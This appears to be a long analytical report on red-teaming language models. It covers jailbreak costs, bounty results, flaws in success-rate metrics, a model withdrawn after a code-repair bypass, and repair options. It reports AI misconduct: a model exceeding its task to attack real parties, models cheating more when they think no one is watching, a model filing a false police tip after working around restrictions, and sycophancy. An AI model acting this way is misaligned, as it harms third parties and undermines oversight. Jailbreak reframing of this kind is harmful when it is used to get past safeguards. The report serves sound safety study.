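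Project Zero waits 30 days after a patch before publishing details, so that users have time to install it. Users of a hosted model have nothing to install, so finders can publish sooner after a fix. No waiting period is long enough for every copy of an open-weight model to receive a fix. A deadline can still give the people who run those copies time to add their own filters, and the developer time to correct the next release.

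## Controlled tests: what red teaming of language models finds and misses

Software records show how people find flaws in products already in use. For language models, there is more direct evidence from trials in which skilled testers attack a particular system and record how long it takes them. The testers usually succeed, but breaking the best-protected systems now takes them hours or days rather than minutes, as it did before. These trials provide much less evidence about failures that nobody is trying to cause.

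### How long an expert needs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models since November 2023. By December 2025 it had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The answers its testers extracted were nearly as accurate as those of an equally capable model with no safeguards. AISI reported another universal jailbreak in the spring of 2026.

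AISI's best-known figures compare two models released six months apart. In both tests, an expert tried to get answers to biological questions that the developer had trained the model to refuse. The expert needed about 10 minutes with the first model and more than 7 hours with the second, roughly 40 times as long.

These "expert hours" are the time a skilled red teamer works before finding a universal jailbreak that succeeds on a high share of the forbidden requests. Counting stops at the first such jailbreak, so the figure does not indicate how many others exist. It also excludes the expert's years of practice, and AISI expects a novice would take far longer. Xander Davies, who works on these tests, calls time to attack "a pretty rough metric" in *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025).

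The fortyfold increase, from 10 minutes to seven hours, partly reflects the difference between reusing an old attack and inventing a new one. The expert broke the first model with a publicly known vulnerability, so the 10 minutes exclude the time someone else spent finding it. The second model required a new jailbreak, but only the first attacker has to spend seven hours, because others can reuse a published jailbreak until the developer blocks it.

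Protection also varies widely among models on sale at the same time, and within a single model.

| What AISI's testers compared | Quicker to break | Slower to break |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological requests | About 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| One model, by type of request | About 10 minutes for other harmful requests | About 5 hours for biological misuse |
| Recent models from different developers | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

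Developers have put most of their effort into preventing biological misuse, often by adding classifiers that detect only that subject. A model can therefore do well in a developer's published tests and still produce toxic content for a user on launch day. AISI found that the model answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak, even within a protected subject. Open-weight models are much easier to misuse because anyone running a copy can turn off the safeguards.

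Smarter models are not reliably harder to attack. AISI and Gray Swan AI ran a public competition, the Agent Security Challenge, in which people attacked many models in a range of situations. AISI then compared each model's resistance to a selection of these attacks with its score on GPQA, a test of advanced science questions. Differences in GPQA scores accounted for only about 10% of the differences in resistance. Davies attributes the recent progress mainly to developers' investment in safeguards. If he is right, a developer cannot assume its next model will be at least as safe as the last, and has to test each one afresh.

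### What a jailbreak costs in 2026

In the summer of 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost of jailbreaking the leading models of four developers (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The researchers collected 67 known techniques, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tried 1,000 random combinations, and another 500 chosen by one experienced red teamer, on these models. The requests covered five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. A combination counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one subject.

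| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Unknown, as none turned up |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Unknown, as none turned up |

Skill made a large difference. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations worked, compared with 6% of the random ones. But the expert mostly did better where random search had already succeeded. Across the two weaker models and five subjects, the two methods' success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93. A developer can therefore use a cheap automated search to learn which subjects need an expert's attention.

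The expert built the 385 successes from a small set of favourite techniques, so blocking a few of those might remove most of them.

The zeros are good news for Anthropic and OpenAI, but many jailbreaks could still exist. By the rule of three, no successes in 1,000 random trials means that up to 0.3% of the combinations could still work, or about 300,000 out of 100 million. The automated graders also missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks in a sample that people checked. Timm and colleagues tested only fixed attacks. They left out methods that adapt to the model's replies, which they describe as particularly effective against the most robust targets. AISI's experts can adapt their attacks, so their record of breaking every system does not conflict with these zeros.

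### The bounties on Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers from a written set of rules to block requests and answers about weapons of mass destruction. The company has repeatedly paid outsiders to attack the classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2025 design with three successors. The red teamers, organised with help from the bounty company HackerOne, looked for a single method of getting answers to eight forbidden questions.

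A method counted as universal if it produced answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give, and as a high-risk vulnerability if it did so for more than five.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty | Time to find them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 27 hours on average for the universal ones |
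| First successor | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 100 hours for the universal one |
| Second successor | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 33 hours on average for the high-risk ones |
| Version for general use | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 30 hours for the high-risk one |

The rate of high-risk vulnerabilities per attempt fell by almost three quarters from the first system to the last, but the counts are small. If the last system had been no better than the first, its 198,000 attempts would still have produced at most one high-risk vulnerability about 12% of the time, and no universal jailbreak about 32% of the time. The evidence of improvement is stronger for the three successors together, which had 8 high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time. Both calculations treat all attempts as equal, although the questions, the payments and the protected model changed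 between trials.

The red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last system without finding a universal jailbreak. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a rate as high as one universal jailbreak per 580 hours of similar work, which a thousand people would complete in 35 minutes.

Nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the second successor in 569,000 attempts. But Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that expert red teamers outside the bounty did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty result accurately described what its own participants could do, but it did not hold for a group with other skills and tools.

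A developer can always stop more attacks by refusing more requests, so the refusal rate matters too. The version for general use blocked 0.05% of ordinary traffic, compared with 0.38% for the system that Anthropic first described in 2025, so the gains in protection did not come from blocking more ordinary requests. It also needs far less computing power than its predecessors.

An attack that gets past a classifier can also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues measured how two successful attacks affected Claude Opus 4 on a set of difficult science questions. Its accuracy was 74.2% without an attack, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. An attacker may therefore get a long, confident answer that is wrong. But the gap between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a third that reduces accuracy less.

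### Why success rates from different tests seldom match

Many red-teaming studies report an attack success rate, such as "this method worked on 89% of harmful requests", and readers compare these rates between models or methods. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many of these comparisons are meaningless because the studies define success differently.

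Huang and colleagues, for example, compared two attack methods on Llama 2, an older open-weight model from Meta. One method had a success rate of 89% and the other 31%. But the first counted as successful if any of its 392 attempts at a request worked, while the second was judged on a single final answer.

If we assume for simplicity that every request is equally hard and every attempt is independent, a method that works 0.56% of the time has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts (1 − 0.9944³⁹²). Under the same assumptions, a method that works 31% of the time reaches 89% after only six attempts (1 − 0.69⁶). The second method could therefore be about 55 times as effective per attempt, despite its lower published score.

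Chouldechova and colleagues also measured the effect of repetition alone. Chu and colleagues had put 160 supposedly harmful requests to a Llama 2 model once each, with no jailbreak, and reported a success rate of 31%. When Chouldechova and colleagues made each request 50 times, at least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in Chu and colleagues' study had scored 88% with about as many attempts, and most of the others had scored below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the comparison is approximate. Still, much of the success attributed to an attacker's ingenuity may come from repeated attempts. Llama 2 is several generations old, and providers of today's hosted models use separate classifiers and can suspend the account of someone who keeps trying, so the 83% can't be assumed to apply to those models.

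A single-attempt success rate does not determine the rate over many attempts. If a model always complies with 20 of 100 requests and never with the other 80, the success rate is 20% after one attempt and after fifty. If it instead complies with each of the 100 requests a fifth of the time, the single-attempt rate is also 20%, but the rate after fifty attempts is almost 100%. Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this in Llama 2. The single-attempt rate stayed near 20% across most of the settings they tried, while the rate over 49 attempts varied widely.

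Developers therefore need to report both the single-attempt rate, which is closer to what an ordinary user would meet by accident, and the many-attempt rate, which is closer to what a determined attacker would achieve.

Even with equal numbers of attempts, mistakes in judging the answers can distort the result. Researchers usually use another model to classify answers as harmful or harmless, and its mistakes may differ from one target to the next. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each fail half the time, and the judge model classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. The measured failure rates are nevertheless 60% and 46%, because the judge produces more false alarms than missed failures for the first system and more missed failures than false alarms for the second.

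The same arithmetic suggests that FAR.AI's counts are too low. Its graders missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks and raised false alarms on 2.3% of harmless answers. If those rates applied evenly, a combination that worked on 90% of requests would score only about 69%, below the 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak.

The requests can also be badly chosen. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that Chu and colleagues had used as violations of OpenAI's policy on political activities, and judged one to be a clear violation, seven to be borderline and two to be allowed, so a model that answers those last two has not failed.

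The term "universal jailbreak" has the same problem. A method that got full answers to seven of eight questions would meet FAR.AI's threshold but not Anthropic's. AISI's 7 hours, the bounty's 30 hours and FAR.AI's $58 therefore cannot be compared directly, and each is useful mainly for comparing systems within its own test.

### Long use, other languages and connected tools

In most of these trials, someone seeks a forbidden answer in a short exchange. FAR.AI, for example, sent each model one message, sometimes followed by a scripted reply. Such tests are a poor way to find failures that build up over weeks of ordinary use.

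Problems that appear only in long conversations are hard to find, partly because each test takes many exchanges. If a problem appears only after 200 exchanges, a team that can run 200,000 exchanges can test just 1,000 conversations. Even if all of them go well, the problem could still affect 0.3% of long conversations. Time is also a limit, whatever the budget, because a team with six weeks cannot observe what happens to people who have used a chatbot every day for six months.

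Repeating tests in each language multiplies the work, which helps to explain why most testing is in English, as Majumdar and colleagues complained. Repeating the 1,736 hours of the last classifier trial in 50 languages would take 86,800 hours, or more than 40 years for one person working full time. Testers can sample a few languages instead, but the safeguards may be weaker in the ones they leave out.

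Connected tools create failures that no conversation would reveal, and the number of possible interactions grows quickly with each added tool. An assistant with 20 tools has 190 possible pairs, and a failure may occur only with one particular pair.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a July 2026 test of how well Claude Mythos 5 could break into a simulated computer network. AISI gave the model real internet access, as an attacker would have, and turned off its cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond its task and took actions that affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the true rate under those conditions could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. A test without real internet access could not have harmed anyone, but it might not have exposed the problem.

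AISI responded by pausing its riskiest cyber tests. It resumed most of its testing after about two months, with tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring of each run (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). The changes were sensible, but they make the tests less like the conditions customers will use the model in.

Simulation can close some of that gap. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the test in a simulated environment and found that the model still frequently attacked people outside its task. It found similar results in models from other developers. However, the researchers knew what to rebuild only because the real incident had already happened.

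Software testers also struggle with rare combinations of components, but they can usually rerun a program easily in an isolated copy of its real environment. Copying the internet and the people on it to test an AI agent is much harder. A test that finds no problems before release is therefore weaker evidence of safety for an agent with tools than for ordinary software.

### Models that suspect a test

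People who test a model's conduct assume that it would act the same way if nobody were testing it, and that assumption has become harder to defend. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports on AISI's tests of models before release and finds that many of the properties that allow people to catch a misbehaving AI agent are weakening, some faster than expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that in 96% of runs of one of these tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation.

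Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2 looked for signs inside the model that it was treating a situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice. They found such signs in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, takes these figures from Anthropic's documentation and criticises the company for hardly estimating how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

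A small experiment suggests that telling a model its behavior is being measured can change that behavior substantially. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports results from a task that offered a tempting way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the task included a line saying that it measured how AI agents behave. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

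If testers saw the 7% and customers got the 34%, the test would understate the problem by a factor of about five. The result comes from a couple of days' work on a single task, and the author calls it very tentative. An explicit announcement may also affect a model more than its own inferences do. But the two versions behaved differently, so a correction worked out on one model may be useless for the next.

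A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse. During AISI's cyber test and the later simulations, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues found that it frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated. A developer who discounts such failures as artefacts of the test could miss real ones.

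Testers rely partly on a model's written reasoning to tell whether it suspects a test, but that reasoning is becoming less reliable as evidence. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve competition mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing down any steps. 凤凰网 reports that no earlier model tested by AISI could do this with problems that would take longer than about 6 minutes. A model that can solve such problems without written steps could also suspect a test without writing that down. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that awareness of tests may be more common than the company believes.

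Test awareness matters less for jailbreaks than for a model's own conduct. A separate classifier works the same way whether or not the model it protects detects a test, and an attacker who extracts a dangerous recipe has it even if the model detected one. Test awareness matters most for flattery, cheating and unauthorised actions, because testers want to know how the model behaves when it treats the consequences as real. Ordinary software bugs seldom depend on whether anyone is testing, so a clean red-teaming result for these behaviours deserves less trust than a clean software test.

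### What testing achieves anyway

People who defend testing before release can accept all these limits, because their case does not require testers to find everything. They can first point to the effort an attack takes. Someone with a passing interest in causing harm may give up long before the seventh hour, or may lack the skill to succeed. AISI argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models can create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know that a dangerous capability exists but malicious users cannot yet easily access it. Governments and companies can use that time to prepare.

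Testing also removes the failures that anyone could find. FAR.AI built its attacks mostly from public techniques. Two of the four developers had blocked these techniques well enough that none of FAR.AI's 1,500 combinations was universal against their models. Timm and colleagues argue that the other developers could have prevented their failures with publicly described methods that competitors already use. Removing common failures helps ordinary users even if thousands of rarer ones remain.

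Third, testers show developers where to make repairs. Cunningham and colleagues attacked the 2025 classifiers, found two types of attack that got through, and redesigned the system to address them. The first redesign had about half as many high-risk vulnerabilities per attempt. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI has identified dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. But AISI has no legal power to demand access, so only developers that invite it in get this benefit.

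Repairs may not extend beyond the subjects developers concentrate on. FAR.AI's expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biological requests in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. In the other four subjects, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more.

Raising the cost of an attack deters some attackers more than others. At $200 an hour, seven hours of expert work would cost $1,400, which might stop a curious teenager but not a criminal group or a government. Davies warns that whenever defenders have improved, his own team has responded with more sophisticated attacks. Attackers who find one model too expensive to break can also try another company's model, and in July 2026 a universal jailbreak for one such model cost about $58.

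## Case reports: weaknesses that surfaced after testing

Controlled tests measure how well a model resists selected testers. Once it is released, anyone can attack it, and a few of the failures found after release are documented well enough to date each stage. The most complete record is of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026 after thousands of hours of red teaming and had to withdraw three days later. Two other cases, a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users and a false tip to the police, did not involve an attack on the model.

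### What testers found before Fable 5's release

Anthropic released one model in two forms. Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a few security partners. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers that look for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry. When a classifier blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead. Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards in the month before launch, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

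Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes how testers attacked the cyber safeguards. Most testers had to get the model to complete realistic attacks, such as exploiting a vulnerability or writing ransomware. Anthropic chose tasks that its older models could usually complete, so that a failure would point to the safeguards rather than a lack of ability.

| Testers | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
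| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for one simple task |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| Trajectory Labs, a testing firm | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | At least ten days | A jailbreak that exploited a flaw in Firefox, and others for simpler tasks |
| AISI | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions about attacks, and some multi-step attacks, but none reliably complete |
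| Anthropic's automated red teamer | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per task | Completed 5% of short tasks, against 57% on Opus 4.8 |

Nobody found a universal jailbreak, defined in these tests as one that unlocks most or all cyber tasks. But by the rule of three, 1,000 hours without one is compatible with a rate of one every 333 hours. Participants in the public bounty also spent those hours attacking Opus 4.8, and the results may not fully apply to other models. One part of the safeguards reads the model's internal activity, so Anthropic has to train it separately for each model. Participants also could not automate their attacks on a large scale or rewind a conversation after a block, both of which a real attacker might do.

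AISI had not finished attacking Fable 5's safeguards when Anthropic released the model. Anthropic disclosed in its launch announcement that the institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak. The company thought it was probably impossible to prevent such jailbreaks completely, but hoped to make them so slow and costly that it could catch attackers before they used one on a large scale.

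### Release, withdrawal and return

Within about two days of Fable 5's release, a well-known jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed its safeguards by using several AI agents together. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes screenshots offered as proof, showing material on subjects such as hacking, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic replied that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only public information. It said that getting a model past its own refusals does not disable the separate classifiers, and that it had reviewed recent usage and found no evidence that anyone had obtained dangerous material. The claim may be correct if a jailbreak is defined broadly, since refusal training is also a safeguard, but by Anthropic's account the classifiers were not bypassed.

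Another finding had much larger consequences. On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told US officials that its researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. The 12 June times in the table below are in US Eastern time and come from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), except for the order's arrival at 5:21 pm, which comes from Anthropic.

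| Date in 2026 | Event | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 | |
| By about 11 June | Pliny the Liberator claims a jailbreak | Up to two days |
| 11 June, evening | Amazon reports its finding to US officials | Within about a day |
| 12 June, 1 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models | Less than a day |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | The export-control order arrives | 4 hours 21 minutes |
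| 12 June, about 10 pm | Users lose access | About 4 hours 40 minutes |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again | 14 days |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls | 4 days |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a new classifier | 1 day |

The order barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using either model. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the US government had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

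Fable 5 was available for just over three days and then unavailable for almost nineteen. Outsiders reported a bypass within about two days, while the median wait for the first disclosed vulnerability was 110 days in the software releases that Clark and colleagues studied.

The withdrawal was also fast. The public lost access to the model less than five hours after the order arrived, whereas owners of ordinary software often take weeks to install a patch. But withdrawing a model takes it away from people who were using it safely. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for affected companies, warned that businesses that had built Fable 5 into their own products could lose service, and advised them to look for any tool that called it automatically.

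The two sides give different accounts of 12 June. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, said that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he refused. A source close to the company told Nolan that Anthropic had received no warning of a national security threat before it got its 90 minutes. According to Axios, officials had already spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic may well have known about the finding but thought it too minor to count as a threat.

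The order's stated reason was broader. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Nolan also relays a report by the news site Semafor that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used Amazon's technique. If they were right, the first attack came within about three days of release. But Semafor could not establish what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter with it.

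The government and Anthropic were already in a legal dispute over military uses of Anthropic's models, although Sacks denied any connection. For these reasons, the severity of the response is a poor measure of how serious the weakness was.

### A missed weakness or a minor one

Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for vulnerability disclosure, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She describes it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers took open-source code with known vulnerabilities, and new code in which they had planted flaws, and asked Fable 5 to review it for security issues. It refused, but when they then asked it to fix the code, it did. They took several manual steps to turn the results into scripts that tested whether the fixes worked.

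A script that tests a repair often has to try to trigger the original flaw, so an attacker can also learn from it how to exploit an unpatched machine. Anthropic says that in one case the model produced code that demonstrated how to exploit a vulnerability.

Critics can fairly say that thousands of hours of testing failed to stop a very simple request. *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (Schneier, 2026) describes Fable 5 as the supposedly safe version of a dangerous model and says people bypassed its restrictions within days. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident, and that the order would never have come if the company had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing it.

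The testers may have missed the weakness because Anthropic had asked most of them to complete attacks, and a request to repair code is not an attack. One outside firm, ALICE, noticed that the classifiers blocked borderline requests inconsistently, but it could not complete any of the assigned tasks. Brady and colleagues had described the same pattern in software.

Amazon's finding may have taken more work than the two-day figure suggests. Nobody has published when the researchers started or how many worked on it. Amazon was also a partner in Project Glasswing, so its staff may have known the earlier Mythos model well.

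Anthropic argued that the finding was narrow. On the day of the order, its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described the vulnerabilities as few, minor and already known. The company later gave the same code to other models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. If so, an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could have got the same capabilities from other models that day.

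Moussouris agreed. She also argued that the researchers had made ordinary defensive requests, and that any attempt to block such requests would make the model worse at repairing software. She is well qualified to judge, but Anthropic chose to show her the report, and few other outsiders had read it.

However, the comparison with weaker models shows only that these particular answers gave attackers nothing new. Amazon's researchers used known and planted flaws, which made their results easy to check but left open what the same technique would extract from Fable 5 if someone applied it to difficult code with flaws that weaker models cannot find. Anthropic maintains that the technique exposed only routine defensive work and none of the abilities that set the Mythos models apart.

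The Decoder's *US government forces Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* called it ironic that Anthropic, after months of warning about the dangers of its Mythos models, had to argue that existing models were just as capable. The two positions are compatible, because the warnings were about the model without its safeguards and the later argument was about the little that had got past them.

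On the evidence so far, Anthropic was probably right that the finding was minor, and its critics were right that the tests were incomplete. The testers had not blocked this technique, but the type of weakness was already known. AISI had needed only a few hours to get answers about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and Anthropic published that result on launch day. The testers had also predicted, fairly accurately, that a skilled person could find narrow jailbreaks but no universal one. As of 30 June nobody had reported a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, and Timm and colleagues found none in their 1,500 combinations that summer.

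Anthropic reports that the new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, although it also stops more harmless programming requests. If 1% of attempts succeeded, and each were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says the few answers that get through may not contain enough detail to help an attacker. The 99% figure covers only the reported technique, not other ways of presenting an attack as a repair.

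Before the order, Anthropic and the government had no shared standard for how serious a jailbreak must be to justify a withdrawal. Anthropic and its partners have since drafted a severity scale, and the company has opened a channel for reports. According to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters, Lutnick reserved the government's right to reimpose the controls in his letter lifting them, if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

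### A flattering update that passed its tests

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it praised almost anything they wrote. It also endorsed their doubts and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) how the update had passed testing.

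The update had done well in OpenAI's standard evaluations. In a trial comparing it with the old version, the small share of users who received it seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who try out a new model by talking to it, said that its behaviour felt slightly off. They were mostly concerned about its tone, and none of them explicitly reported flattery. OpenAI had no pre-launch evaluation that measured flattery. It released the update because of the good test results, despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

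OpenAI reacted quickly once the update was public. By Sunday 27 April, two days after the rollout ended, staff could see that something was wrong, and late that night they changed the model's system prompt. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days from the start of the rollout.

The update's flattery was so common that ordinary users saw it within days, so rarity does not explain why OpenAI's tests missed it. Common failures should turn up first in testing, but only if testers recognise them as failures. People tend to like flattery, at least at first, so a test of what users like could record it as an improvement. More trials of the same kind would only have made OpenAI more confident in the update.

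OpenAI had also begun training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thought might have weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. If so, the same kind of feedback helped cause the problem and then hide it. Only people who did not rely on ratings gave a warning. A developer can therefore gain more from letting a few experienced testers delay a launch than from enlarging a test that measures the wrong thing.

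### A false tip to the police

In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. No attacker had tricked it. Anthropic disclosed on 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most of these cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

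The police had marked Claude's false tip as spam, so it probably did little damage. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. Anthropic described the overall impact of its models' actions as minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Anthropic had released Haiku 4.5 in October 2025, so by then it had been in public use for about nine months. It was not among the company's most capable models, which usually get the most thorough tests. An AI system that can fill in forms on any website can fail in far more ways than any test before release could cover.

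Detection took much longer here than in the other two cases, probably because the false tip left no dissatisfied user and the people who received it had no obvious reason to connect it with an AI company. In the other cases, users of GPT-4o read the flattering answers themselves, and Amazon's researchers were looking for a bypass. To find the false tip, somebody had to search the records of what the model had done.

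How long a developer keeps such records also matters. Anthropic now requires 30 days of retention for all traffic on Fable 5, partly so that it can investigate new jailbreaks. That was long enough to check the claims made in the first week. But if a customer's copy of the model took an action like the false tip, and the first sign of it came two months later, Anthropic would normally have deleted the conversation by then.

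### How failures become public

A single case is enough to prove that a kind of failure happens. The July 2026 case, for example, shows that a model can contact the police without being asked. But a single case is very little evidence of how often a failure happens, because the number of occasions on which it could have happened is usually unknown.

Even when the total number of updates is known, it may be too small to give a useful estimate of the failure rate. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year. If exactly one of the five went badly wrong, the underlying failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 72%.

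Nobody knows how much effort went into attacking Fable 5 during its first three days. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. If one in 10,000 of 100 million users had spent an hour trying to break it, that would total 10,000 hours, ten times as much as the public bounty. Two disputed findings after 10,000 hours of attacks would suggest that the safeguards held up well, but the same number after 200 hours would suggest that they held up poorly.

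Cases also get publicity for reasons that have little to do with how serious they are. Before the launch, AISI got Fable 5 to answer questions about attacks and sometimes to carry out several steps of one. That result was arguably more worrying than Amazon's, but it appeared on one page of a very long document. Amazon's finding became world news because Amazon executives called the White House and the government shut the model down.

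Failures that fit in a screenshot are easier to report. A user can post a chatbot's absurd compliment in seconds, but cannot easily show that its advice has been slightly too agreeable for six months. A collection of public incidents will therefore overrepresent sudden, visible failures relative to slow ones. It will also include some that never happened as described, if Anthropic is right that some of Pliny the Liberator's examples came from a different model.

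The public record also depends on what developers investigate and disclose. The false tip became public because Anthropic investigated its models' actions and published what it found. A rival that kept no records of its models' actions, or never searched them, would have fewer known incidents and would appear safer in a comparison based on them.

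## Repairing a deployed model and staffing for it

Testing before release will miss some weaknesses, and the harm from those weaknesses depends partly on which repairs a developer can make and how long each one takes. OpenAI needed about a day to replace the flattering version of GPT-4o with the previous one. Anthropic took up to 18 days to train a new classifier for Fable 5, and the public could not use the model in the meantime. The quickest repairs tend to reach few people or leave the cause in place.

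### Six kinds of repair

| Repair | Time needed | Whom it reaches | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking an account | Minutes | One account holder | The attacker can open another account |
| Changing the system prompt | Hours | Everyone using that product | Can alter unrelated answers |
| Withdrawing the model | Under five hours for Fable 5 | Everyone | Harmless users lose the model too |
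| Rolling back to an earlier version | About a day for GPT-4o | Everyone | Undoes improvements and brings back old weaknesses |
| Updating a classifier | From 16 hours to a few weeks | Everyone whose requests it reads | Can block more harmless requests |
| Retraining the model | Probably weeks, with testing | Everyone on the new version | Can change behaviour on any prompt |

Blocking an account stops an attacker who has only one. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts. Some attackers also use credentials stolen from businesses, so blocking the account cuts off the business too.

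A system prompt is the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user types anything. Changing it is quick because the model itself stays the same, but that is also why it may not be enough. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt a day before it began the rollback, and Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, described the change as a temporary fix. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, tried the same thing in July 2025 after Grok posted antisemitic messages. According to Maginative, he spent several hours on the system prompt and concluded that the underlying model was the problem.

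xAI traced the July failure to an update that had accidentally restored old instructions. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the bot. Instructions can therefore cause a failure as well as correct one, and developers need to test changes to them as they would test any other update.

A rollback removes only what the latest update introduced. It worked on GPT-4o's flattery because the flattery came from that update, but it would not stop a jailbreak that also worked on the earlier version. A rollback also does not always reach everyone at once. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying on 29 April 2025 that free users had the old version back but paying users were still waiting.

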